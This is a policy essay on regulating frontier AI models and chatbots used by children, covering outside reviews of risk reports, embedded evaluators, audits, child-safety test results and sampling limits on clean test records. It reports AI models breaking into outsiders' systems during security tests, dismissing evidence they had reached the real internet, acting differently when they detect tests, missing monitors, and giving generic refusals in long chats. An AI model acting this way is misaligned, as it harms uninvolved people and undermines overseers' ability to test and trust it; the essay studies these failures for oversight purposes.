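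Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misalignment into eight claims. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that its monitoring and security would probably stop most of the remaining paths to catastrophe. The report lists ways this case could be wrong. For example, the models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

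METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

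The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. If a model is safe only because it can't do much harm, that safety is lost once a successor can, whereas safety that comes from good monitoring might carry over to the next model. A regulator told only that the risk was low would miss this difference, and so would a board committee checking whether the company had stayed within its limits.

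Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the company's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. The review appeared on October 20, about three months after the date of the models it covered.

METR has reviewed other parts of Anthropic's reports in more depth. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer choices too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating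 it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence.

The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. A company that interprets uncertain evidence about its own models can be late to conclude that they have crossed such a threshold, especially if that conclusion would oblige it to slow down or spend more on safeguards.

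### Would a legal duty to file have helped?

Anthropic had already written a report assessing the right danger at length, but still couldn't produce convincing evidence about it. That was the main problem, and a duty to file a report would not have solved it. MediaLab, by contrast, broke the law by never assessing the risks to children on Imgur, which a regulator could establish without knowing how to run an image-sharing site.

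The law can do more about some of the problems that METR and others found than about others. Anyone with the survey responses could have caught the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a "no". The August report also disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers, which are software filters that block dangerous requests, had left a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. According to the blog post on the report, this led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. An auditor with access to the system's logs might have found the gap much sooner. Regulators already know how to require checks like these, because they resemble checking whether a children's app keeps location tracking off.

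Misalignment is harder to test for because a model that hides its goals may pass every test the developer gives it. If a statute had required Anthropic to "demonstrate" that its models were not misaligned, the company could not have done so honestly with current methods. It would have had to stop using its models or overstate its evidence. A statute that required it only to "assess" misalignment would have produced something like the document METR criticized.

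A better drafted duty would have helped in other ways. It would apply to developers that publish much less than Anthropic does. It could require a company to state how much of its confidence comes from limited capabilities and how much from safeguards, so that readers know when its conclusion no longer holds. It could also require a written answer to each criticism from an outside reviewer, which Anthropic is not obliged to give METR. Article 37 of the DSA similarly gives a platform that receives audit recommendations a month to explain how it will carry them out, or why it won't.

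Legal penalties might also discourage candor, just as lawsuits can. Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap and listed its doubts in a report that was mostly voluntary. SB 53 reduces this risk by penalizing materially false or misleading statements but exempting those a company made reasonably and in good faith. This gives companies a reason to state their doubts, because overstating certainty makes a report more likely to mislead.

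### Learning without a record of disasters

Regulators of children's online safety can roughly measure the harms they want to reduce by surveying children, as Ofcom does. Regulators of frontier models can't measure harms this way, because the rules aim to prevent events that have never happened.

A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If a developer's agents have completed 10 million tasks without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 10 million per task. At that rate, a billion tasks next year would mean 300 catastrophes. The calculation also assumes that next year's tasks and models resemble this year's, which is unlikely.

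Developers do have near misses to learn from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of these cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which dated from January. The company came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

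The fourth case came to light while the company was preparing for METR's review, before METR had examined anything. Preparing for an outside reader was enough to reveal a gap in the company's own search. This is good evidence for outside checks, although one episode can't show how often they would help. It is also a reason for regulators to ask how a company searched as well as what it found, since the three original cases looked like a complete answer.

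The reporting rules may miss such incidents. Most of the "critical safety incidents" in *California SB 53* involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a stranger's server without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not qualify. If the worst harms are too rare to count, a law should require systematic reporting of near misses, but SB 53 covers few of them.

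### Risk before release

Children's online safety rules mostly concern products that children can use, so a company can comply by finishing its assessment before launch. A frontier model can be dangerous before then, because its developer may use it internally for months to write code and run experiments. During that time, a misaligned model might tamper with the next model's training or run copies of itself without permission.

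Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the breach arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. A tester who receives only the finished model can't check whether the monitoring software covers every internal use or what staff do when it raises an alarm.

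SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send confidential reports on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But these reports are summaries written by the company, and the office mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. A developer could also train a model and start using it internally between reports.

A trigger based on internal use would fit the danger better. The developer would assess a model before giving it access to the company's code or computers, and again before extending that access. Anthropic's risk report includes a section on the company's review before internal deployment, so the idea is practical. But this trigger would bring a regulator into everyday research decisions. A company that had to file a report for each experimental version would either slow down greatly or file reports that nobody reads.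 The law could limit the duty to models more capable than any the company has already assessed.

Outsiders can examine how AI companies use their own models internally if the companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally. Assessing several developers together can reveal whether one lacks a safeguard that the others consider normal. However, participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

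### Is there anything to audit against?

An independent audit requires a stated standard. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that took decades to develop. Experts in AI safety disagree about whether frontier developers have made claims precise enough to check in this way.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around a developer's claims about why its models won't subvert its control. Evaluators would look for evidence that confirms or refutes each claim and publish the results. The proposal borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

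Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. A developer may report a good score on an alignment benchmark, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses, testing them in many ways and publishing as much of the evidence as possible so that other researchers can disagree with the conclusions.

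Cotra has the better argument about misalignment, and METR's October review supports it. Anthropic had divided its case into numbered claims, as Apollo recommends, and the reviewers still found that the evidence was not enough to support the conclusion. But Cotra's objection applies much less to ordinary facts about a company's conduct. Claims such as "this filter was on for all users from March to June" and "staff reviewed every alarm within a day" are precise, and a legislature could require audits of them now. It would be a mistake to treat the auditor's approval of such claims as a finding that the model is safe.

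Both approaches risk fixing the standard too early. Ofcom's codes favor measures that companies have already tried, and an official checklist for alignment tests could have the same effect. Developers would optimize for the listed tests, which would then reveal less. Publishing the underlying evidence, as Cotra proposes, gives outside researchers a chance to notice if that happens.

Few people are qualified to assess or audit frontier models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR has too few staff to check a company of Anthropic's size. The shortage affects regulators too. A law that required full audits of every frontier developer in 2027 would probably lead to hurried audits, or to audits by large consulting firms that know more about compliance than about language models. Adam's Law delays its first audits until 2029, which gives an auditing profession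 some time to form, but frontier models will change several times before then.

### Embedded evaluators and statutory auditors

Developers have begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026 and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16.

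The closest legal counterparts are the auditors who examine large online platforms under the DSA.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Auditors under the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | All relevant data and premises, by law |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information | The platform can cut confidential parts from the public version, but regulators get the full report |
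| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays | The platform must publish the report |
| If the company withdraws | The company breaks a voluntary commitment | The company breaks a voluntary commitment | The company breaks the law |

METR's access may be better in practice than a statutory auditor's. Someone who sits among the researchers, uses the same internal tools and hears about problems informally can learn things that a document request would never turn up. OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman pledged employee-level access in September and that the agreements don't provide it. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which requires an "external auditor" but sets no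 minimum level of access. A company can therefore satisfy the Accord with less access than its chief executive promised.

Giving evaluators access is of limited use if readers can't see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

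That concern is legitimate, and here it also involves safety, since a published recipe for faster AI research would speed up everyone's work. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the points that mattered most, and Cotra wants to make that kind of trust unnecessary. The DSA's rule addresses this problem by letting a company protect its secrets from competitors without keeping them from the regulator. SB 53 does less. A company that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction where possible and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to anyone.

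Platforms choose and pay their DSA auditors, who therefore have some reason to keep their clients happy. The law tries to limit this by banning fees that depend on the result, excluding auditors that recently sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit, and barring any firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise lists independence among its criteria for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

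METR has traditionally declined payment from the companies it evaluates, though it has accepted free access to models. Declining payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for the access it needs to do evaluations. The other evaluators Anthropic names include Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models and so has a commercial interest in the models' reputation.

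Gyges thinks METR could not meet the standards that apply to accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

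The objection about authority is stronger than the one about social ties. The field is so small that a strict rule on friendships could disqualify many of the people who understand the models. METR has also repeatedly published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic, including when the company could have vetoed them. But those conclusions did Anthropic little harm, because METR agreed each time that the risk was low. Nobody knows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use just before a profitable release. Such a finding would now cost Anthropic more, because it has filed to sell shares to the public.

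A statute could preserve evaluators' expertise while making them less dependent on the companies they evaluate. It would give approved evaluators a right of access that the company can't cancel, and developers would fund them through a levy paid to the regulator. The evaluators would send the full report to the regulator and publish a version with only the necessary redactions. The regulator would then decide whether the findings require action, which neither METR nor an ordinary auditor can decide for a company. The SAFE AI Act would go further by using government evaluators. This would settle the question of authority, but the government would have to hire from the same small group of experts.

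Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports, and her point applies to all these arrangements. If a second team could run the same tests on the same model and get the same result, a reader would have less need to know who pays the first team or where its staff work. Evaluators can already do this for a network filter or a monitoring log, but they don't yet know how to do it for a model that may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

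## Can design obligations govern how a frontier model behaves?

Design obligations work well for features that a company can switch off, but much of a frontier model's behavior can't be switched off. A video app's engineers can stop autoplay for all teenage users by changing a setting. A chatbot has no such setting for flattery, though the developer can train the model to flatter less, the operator can add instructions against it, and a filter can catch some of the flattering replies that remain. The chatbot will still flatter some users some of the time, and the company can only estimate how often.

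The word "default" also means something different for a trained model. A setting such as an assistant's memory is off by default if its switch starts in the off position. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rules for model behavior, uses "defaults" for the assistant's "best guess" behavior when nobody has stated a preference. Users can shift some of these defaults, such as tone, without asking directly. If the 14-year-old with the song lyrics mentions that he has had an awful day, the assistant may criticize his rhymes more gently, even though no setting has changed.

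A ban on a feature has the same problem. New York prohibits design features that produce flattery, but a trained model flatters at some rate, and the statute doesn't set the rate above which this tendency counts as a feature.

### Four kinds of behavioral duty

Behavioral duties differ in how surely a company can meet them.

| Kind of duty | Example | How a company meets it | How an investigator checks it |
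|---|---|---|---|
| Product setting | No memory, no notifications, one-hour sessions | Ordinary software outside the model | Opens a test account and reads the code |
| Disclosure | A notice that the chatbot is an AI | Fixed text on the screen, or training if the model must say it | Looks at the screen and asks the chatbot |
| Refusal | No instructions for self-harm | Training, instructions and filters | Sends many requests, some of them disguised |
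| Disposition | No flattery, deception or encouragement of dependence | Mostly training and instructions | Grades many whole conversations |

A company can meet a duty about settings almost perfectly because the settings don't depend on what the model says. For example, software can end a session after an hour regardless of the model's output. But these duties leave out much of what worries parents. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* that existing parental controls mostly determine whether, when and where a child can use AI. The 24 parents they interviewed wanted to influence the chatbot's answers.

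Disclosures are more reliable when ordinary software delivers them than when the company leaves them to the model. In one test by the child safety project KORA, Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis hotline that had been out of service since 2023. A company can avoid this mistake by having the app display a number that its staff keep up to date. Legislators can often make a duty easier to enforce by requiring fixed software to do a job that the model does unreliably.

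Refusals depend on the model, but the line between what to refuse and what to allow is usually clear enough for a filter to help. The filter will still miss some cases. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky interactions between young people and generative AI.

Obligations about a model's dispositions are the hardest to enforce because the harm may not lie in any one reply. A system can be unsafe "because of how it manages a relationship" (*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, 2026). A chatbot does no harm by complimenting a boy on a chorus once, but three months of such compliments might persuade him that only the chatbot understands him.

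People disagree about whether to judge an AI companion by single replies or by patterns across conversations. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2025) showed parents and experts in developmental psychology excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI companions. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk if it contained a single worrying element, such as flirtation. The experts looked for repetition and sustained dependence. New York's law is closer to the parents' approach, since one reply can be evidence of a violation. An investigator who used the experts' approach would need weeks of a child's conversations.

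### How researchers test behavior toward minors

In October 2026, Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI. For most of the risks in these studies, researchers had only proposed a remedy. They had built few remedies and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. In tests cited by the review, companion chatbots responded inappropriately to simulated teenage crises nearly 80% of the time and referred the user to relevant support in only 10% of cases.

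The most detailed recent test is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which twelve clinicians helped design. It used 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, covering dangers such as suicide, requests for medical advice, and attachment to the chatbot. One AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another graded the chatbot against 22 safety criteria.

The researchers then copied a conversation at a chosen point and continued each copy differently. In one copy the teenager might accept the chatbot's suggestion to talk to a parent, and in another decline it. Because the copies were identical up to that point, comparing them isolates the effect of the teenager's response. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. About half included added instructions that said the user was a teenager and told the chatbot to put safety first and discourage emotional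 dependence.

The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without these instructions and 24.9% with them. Without the instructions, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are high partly because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. A law that set a maximum failure rate would need to specify how to count failures, since a different rule could greatly change the result.

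The instructions helped with some behaviors much more than others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, though many of the improved replies only partly met the criterion. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Instructions seem to work better when they name a behavior to avoid than when the chatbot has to detect something the teenager has only hinted at.

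The reasoning records available for nine of the chatbots only partly support this explanation. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed a risk, and still failed 58% of the time when it identified the risk but did not plan everything the criterion required. In some cases the chatbot had decided not to suggest help because the teenager had already refused it. A good clinician would also find that situation difficult, and a rule telling chatbots to respect a teenager's wishes could make this failure more common.

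KORA has tested both models and finished products. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. Scores rose by 26 percentage points when KORA told the models that they were talking to a child of a specific age. The models could therefore behave more safely, but their developers had not made that the default. Newer models were not always safer. For example, GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. This is a good reason to require a new assessment when a company replaces the model behind an app.

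In the second test, described in KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI model posing as a child used 11 popular apps in their default mode. Graders failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations. KORA separately inspected each app's sign-up process, settings, safety features and privacy policy. These looked better than the conversations, so an inspector who checked only the settings would have missed many of the problems.

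In these apps, resisting flattery was the best predictor of overall safety. In Herlin's data on models, the best predictor was how often a model referred the child to a trusted adult. A model's safety score had almost no correlation with how far it avoided acting like a human or a companion. This is evidence against relying on a ban on human-like talk to improve general safety, though legislators may still want the ban because such talk misleads children. The correlation with referrals may be partly circular, because graders are likely to give higher safety scores to responses that include a referral.

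Referring a child to an adult can also be the wrong response. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. In about a quarter of 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be hurting the child, the model told the child to turn to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be responsible. A chatbot could send a child back to an abuser by following a simple rule to "involve a parent".

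| Test | Simulated users | Systems | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | Aged 13 to 17 | 18 chatbots | Failed 43.3% of applicable criteria, or 24.9% with teen-aware instructions |
| Herlin | Children | 32 models | Failed in nearly half of scenarios |
| KORA | Aged 10 to 17 | 11 apps | 47% of conversations failed |
| Arif and colleagues | Aged 7 to 11 | 13 models | Scored 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5 with no sign of a child, and above 3.8 when told the age |

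The failure rates are not comparable because each team chose its own scenarios and its own definition of failure. All four teams also relied on AI models to grade the replies. Mock and colleagues checked their grader against clinicians and found good agreement on whether a criterion applied, but only moderate agreement on whether the chatbot had met it. That level of agreement is good enough to show that the problem is large, but a company facing a penalty of $25,000 per violation would challenge the grader.

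A setting designed for an older product may also fail to control a model. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) describes an audit in which Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter set for 11- and 15-year-olds. Google's AI search features still offered instructions for making deepfakes that children could use for bullying, and they failed all five of the auditor's tests for severe harm.

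### Long conversations

Safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where available. The chatbots did fairly well when a tester sent one explicit message about suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations, where the signs of distress were scattered, their safeguards "degraded dramatically". Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly acknowledged difficulty keeping models safe over long conversations, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026).

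Pressure from the user makes this worse. Without the added instructions, when the simulated teenagers in the study by Mock and colleagues pushed back against a limit, failure rates rose by 11.9 percentage points for helping with substance misuse and 11.8 for diagnosing mental illness. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three open models became steadily less safe under a persistent user in conversations of up to 101 turns.

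Users can also pressure a model in a friendly way. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) includes ten dialogues in which a teenager builds a relationship with the chatbot, then appeals to its loyalty or asks it to keep a secret. The model that did best overall in the paper's multi-turn test still partly or clearly facilitated the risk in six of the ten. That is too few dialogues to give a precise rate, but a lonely teenager might talk to a companion app this way.

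Longer conversations can get worse without becoming more dangerous. Arif and colleagues found that quality often fell over five turns, mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support. A regulator that counted only harmful replies would miss this decline and might even encourage it, since a chatbot can avoid harmful replies by refusing every request.

A legal duty to test a model would therefore need to require long conversations, or companies could comply by testing only single questions. Even 20 exchanges are few compared with months of nightly use. Product settings may help. A one-hour limit ends a conversation before it gets very long, and switching off memory makes the chatbot start afresh the next day. Legislators can require these settings, which companies can reliably provide, to limit the harm from a disposition that companies can't fully control, though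 none of these tests measured whether such limits work.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a company tests its assistant in 300,000 conversations and it never encourages self-harm. The failure rate may still be above zero, and the 3/*n* rule of thumb for clean records gives the upper limit. A short calculation shows where the rule comes from. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations all pass is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

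(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300,000, or one failure in 100,000 conversations. An assistant with a billion weekly users who each have one conversation a week could still fail 10,000 times a week. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. To show that failures happen less than once a week, the company would need 3 billion tests with no failures, three times the number of real conversations in that week.

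Even this bound depends on several assumptions:

- **The tests are independent.** Mock and colleagues ran about 900 conversations for each chatbot with each set of instructions, but they developed all of them from 106 scenarios. If a chatbot had passed every one, the bound would be 0.3% if all 900 counted as independent and 2.8% if only the scenarios did.
- **The tests resemble real use.** Short conversations with a simulated teenager reveal little about what happens after months with a real one.
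- **The grader catches every failure.** If it misses one in three, the bound rises by half, to 15,000 failures a week.
- **The model stays the same.** An update after the test may change the rate, and so may anything that makes the model behave differently during tests.

Tests are much better at measuring common failures than at ruling out rare ones. If a chatbot encourages dependence in 15% of conversations, 1,000 independent tests will measure that rate to within about two percentage points. A regulator could therefore set a maximum rate for flattery and enforce it on a modest budget. It could also require the rate to fall each year as training methods improve.

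A maximum failure rate is harder to accept for grave harms. If the law allowed one failure in 1,000 conversations, an assistant with a billion conversations a week could fail a million times and still comply. Few legislators would vote for that limit if the failure were encouraging a child's suicide. For such harms, a company needs further protection that doesn't rely on the model, such as a separate filter, a human who reviews alarms, or a fixed crisis message.

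### Agents that harm strangers

Most child safety duties protect the person using the product, but an AI agent can cause harm where no user needs protecting. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models running security tests broke into the systems of outsiders who had nothing to do with the tests. Age checks, break reminders and notices that Claude is an AI would have made no difference.

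Anthropic faulted the models for recklessness, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm, and for biased reasoning, because they tended to dismiss evidence that they had left the simulation and reached the real internet. Researchers replayed parts of the most serious case with stronger evidence that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

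The distinction between settings and dispositions is useful here too. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Internet isolation is a setting, and it failed because of human error. The prompts also did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack. A legislature could require both isolation and prompts that name the permitted targets, and an inspector could check for them without knowing anything about a model's motives.

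The disposition was harder to correct. When Anthropic built a simulated copy of the situation, the model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is still too often for a company to rely on a model's disposition as a safeguard. But Anthropic also wants models to behave well when other safeguards fail, and these incidents show why. If a company fails to secure its systems, the model's own conduct is the last protection for outsiders.

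Monitoring software gave mixed results. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behavior when the company tested them on it. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the most serious case because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Either kind would satisfy a legal duty to "monitor" agents, so the duty would also need to require evidence that the monitor works on known incidents.

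Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the potential for misconduct this serious. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. More tests of the usual kind would not have helped, however much they lowered the calculated bound on the rate of misconduct, because they did not resemble the situation in which the models failed.

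### Models that recognize tests

The sampling bound also fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose an assistant never flatters in conversations that look artificial but often flatters real teenagers. Artificial conversations would then reveal nothing about the real rate, whether testers ran 300,000 or 3 billion. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, warns that testers may find it harder to draw out the behavior they are looking for as models get better at understanding their situation.

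Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated copy, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the targets had been real. But in the most serious of the original incidents, the model kept stating that it was in a simulation when it had reached the real internet, so a regulator can't assume that a model will distinguish a real system from a simulated one.

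Car regulators have faced a version of this problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during those tests. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone at the company intending it, so a ban on cheating would not be enough.

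The nearest equivalent of a road test is to examine real use, which GovAI also suggests. A company could grade a random sample of teenagers' conversations each month and report the failure rates to a regulator. The sample would represent real use, and the model would have no test to recognize. However, the company would be examining conversations that children thought were private. It could reduce the intrusion by grading with software and reporting only totals, but the regulator would then need to check the software's grades against human grades for some of the conversations.

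### Holding a company to its published rules

A regulator can rely partly on behavioral standards that developers write themselves. The UK design code already requires companies to uphold their own published policies, and some AI developers publish detailed accounts of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that users cannot override, including extra safeguards for under-18s, and a larger set of defaults that users can change.

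In the Spec, OpenAI also makes promises about its own conduct. It commits to optimizing responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment closely resembles what legislators want when they restrict addictive design, and it is easier to enforce than a rule about tone because an investigator could look at the targets OpenAI gave its staff and the signals it used in training. If the company had rewarded the model for keeping teenagers talking, it would have broken the promise regardless of how the model behaved in a test.

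Rules about the model's behavior are harder to treat as promises. OpenAI says the Spec is partly a target and usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training may lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the wrong lesson, or fail to cover an unusual situation. A consumer protection lawyer would struggle to show that OpenAI misled anyone into expecting perfect compliance, because it openly says that compliance is imperfect.

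OpenAI also publishes the results of its own tests, in which GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, gave one Anthropic model an average score of 84% on Anthropic's published principles and GPT-4.1 79% on OpenAI's. Averages like these can hide serious problems, because a model that is always polite but sometimes helps a child hide an eating disorder could still score well.

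If a regulator fined OpenAI for every departure from the Spec, the company would have a reason to publish a weaker one, and developers that publish nothing would face no fines. A better duty would require every large developer to publish its rules, test its models against each one and report the results for each rule. The developer would have to explain any rule it had not tested and any score that fell after an update. GovAI notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a given rule has a corresponding test, or whether an incident is isolated or part of a pattern. Results for each rule would show which rules had been tested and help outsiders judge whether an incident was part of a pattern.

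The UK code supports this approach because compliance depends on whether a company has systems that put its policies into practice. A company whose model sometimes broke a rule could still comply by showing that it had trained the model to follow the rule, measured how often it did and corrected mistakes. It would not comply if it published a rule against flattering children but never tested the model for flattery.

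OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec makes enforcement harder. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganizes the rules around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's agency, and show care. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An investigator can test whether a model praised bad lyrics, but would have more trouble proving that it showed too little "care". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. A regulator would need the examples most in those difficult cases.

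### Do detailed rules freeze current products?

OpenAI relies more on values because models now face situations that no rule anticipated. The same reasoning leads to a common objection to detailed laws, that they fix today's products in place. Sir Jeremy Wright preferred a duty of care to a list partly for this reason.

The history of the Model Spec supports the objection. An earlier version told models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation. OpenAI explains that its models now learn to do this through training and no longer need the instruction, so the company could delete it. If a legislature had made the instruction law, every developer would have had to keep following it, and a company with a better method might have needed permission to use it.

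But OpenAI also gives a good argument for explicit rules. If the only rule were to "be helpful and safe", the public would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make those decisions. Greater intelligence does not settle disagreements about values, so someone would still have to decide whether a 13-year-old's wish for secrecy outweighs a parent's wish to know.

The objection applies most strongly to the duties that are easiest to enforce. A rule against push notifications would not cover a talking bear that calls out "I missed you" when a child walks past. A rule against encouraging dependence would cover both, as well as future products, but enforcing it would require contested judgments about what encourages dependence.

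Legislators can reduce this conflict by putting the aim in the statute and the product details in regulations that expire. The statute might forbid automated attempts to bring an absent child back to a service. The regulations would list the methods this covers, notifications and emails, and the list would lapse unless the regulator reviewed it every two years. A company could also propose another way to achieve the aim, with evidence that it works. The expiry date would force the regulator to look at new products like the bear and to drop rules that no longer serve a purpose.

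This arrangement suits Britain better than the United States, where a legislature would have to put more of the detail in the statute and amend it more often. In either country, the regulator would need staff who understand how the products are changing, and companies would have to tell the regulator about a new design before it reached millions of children.
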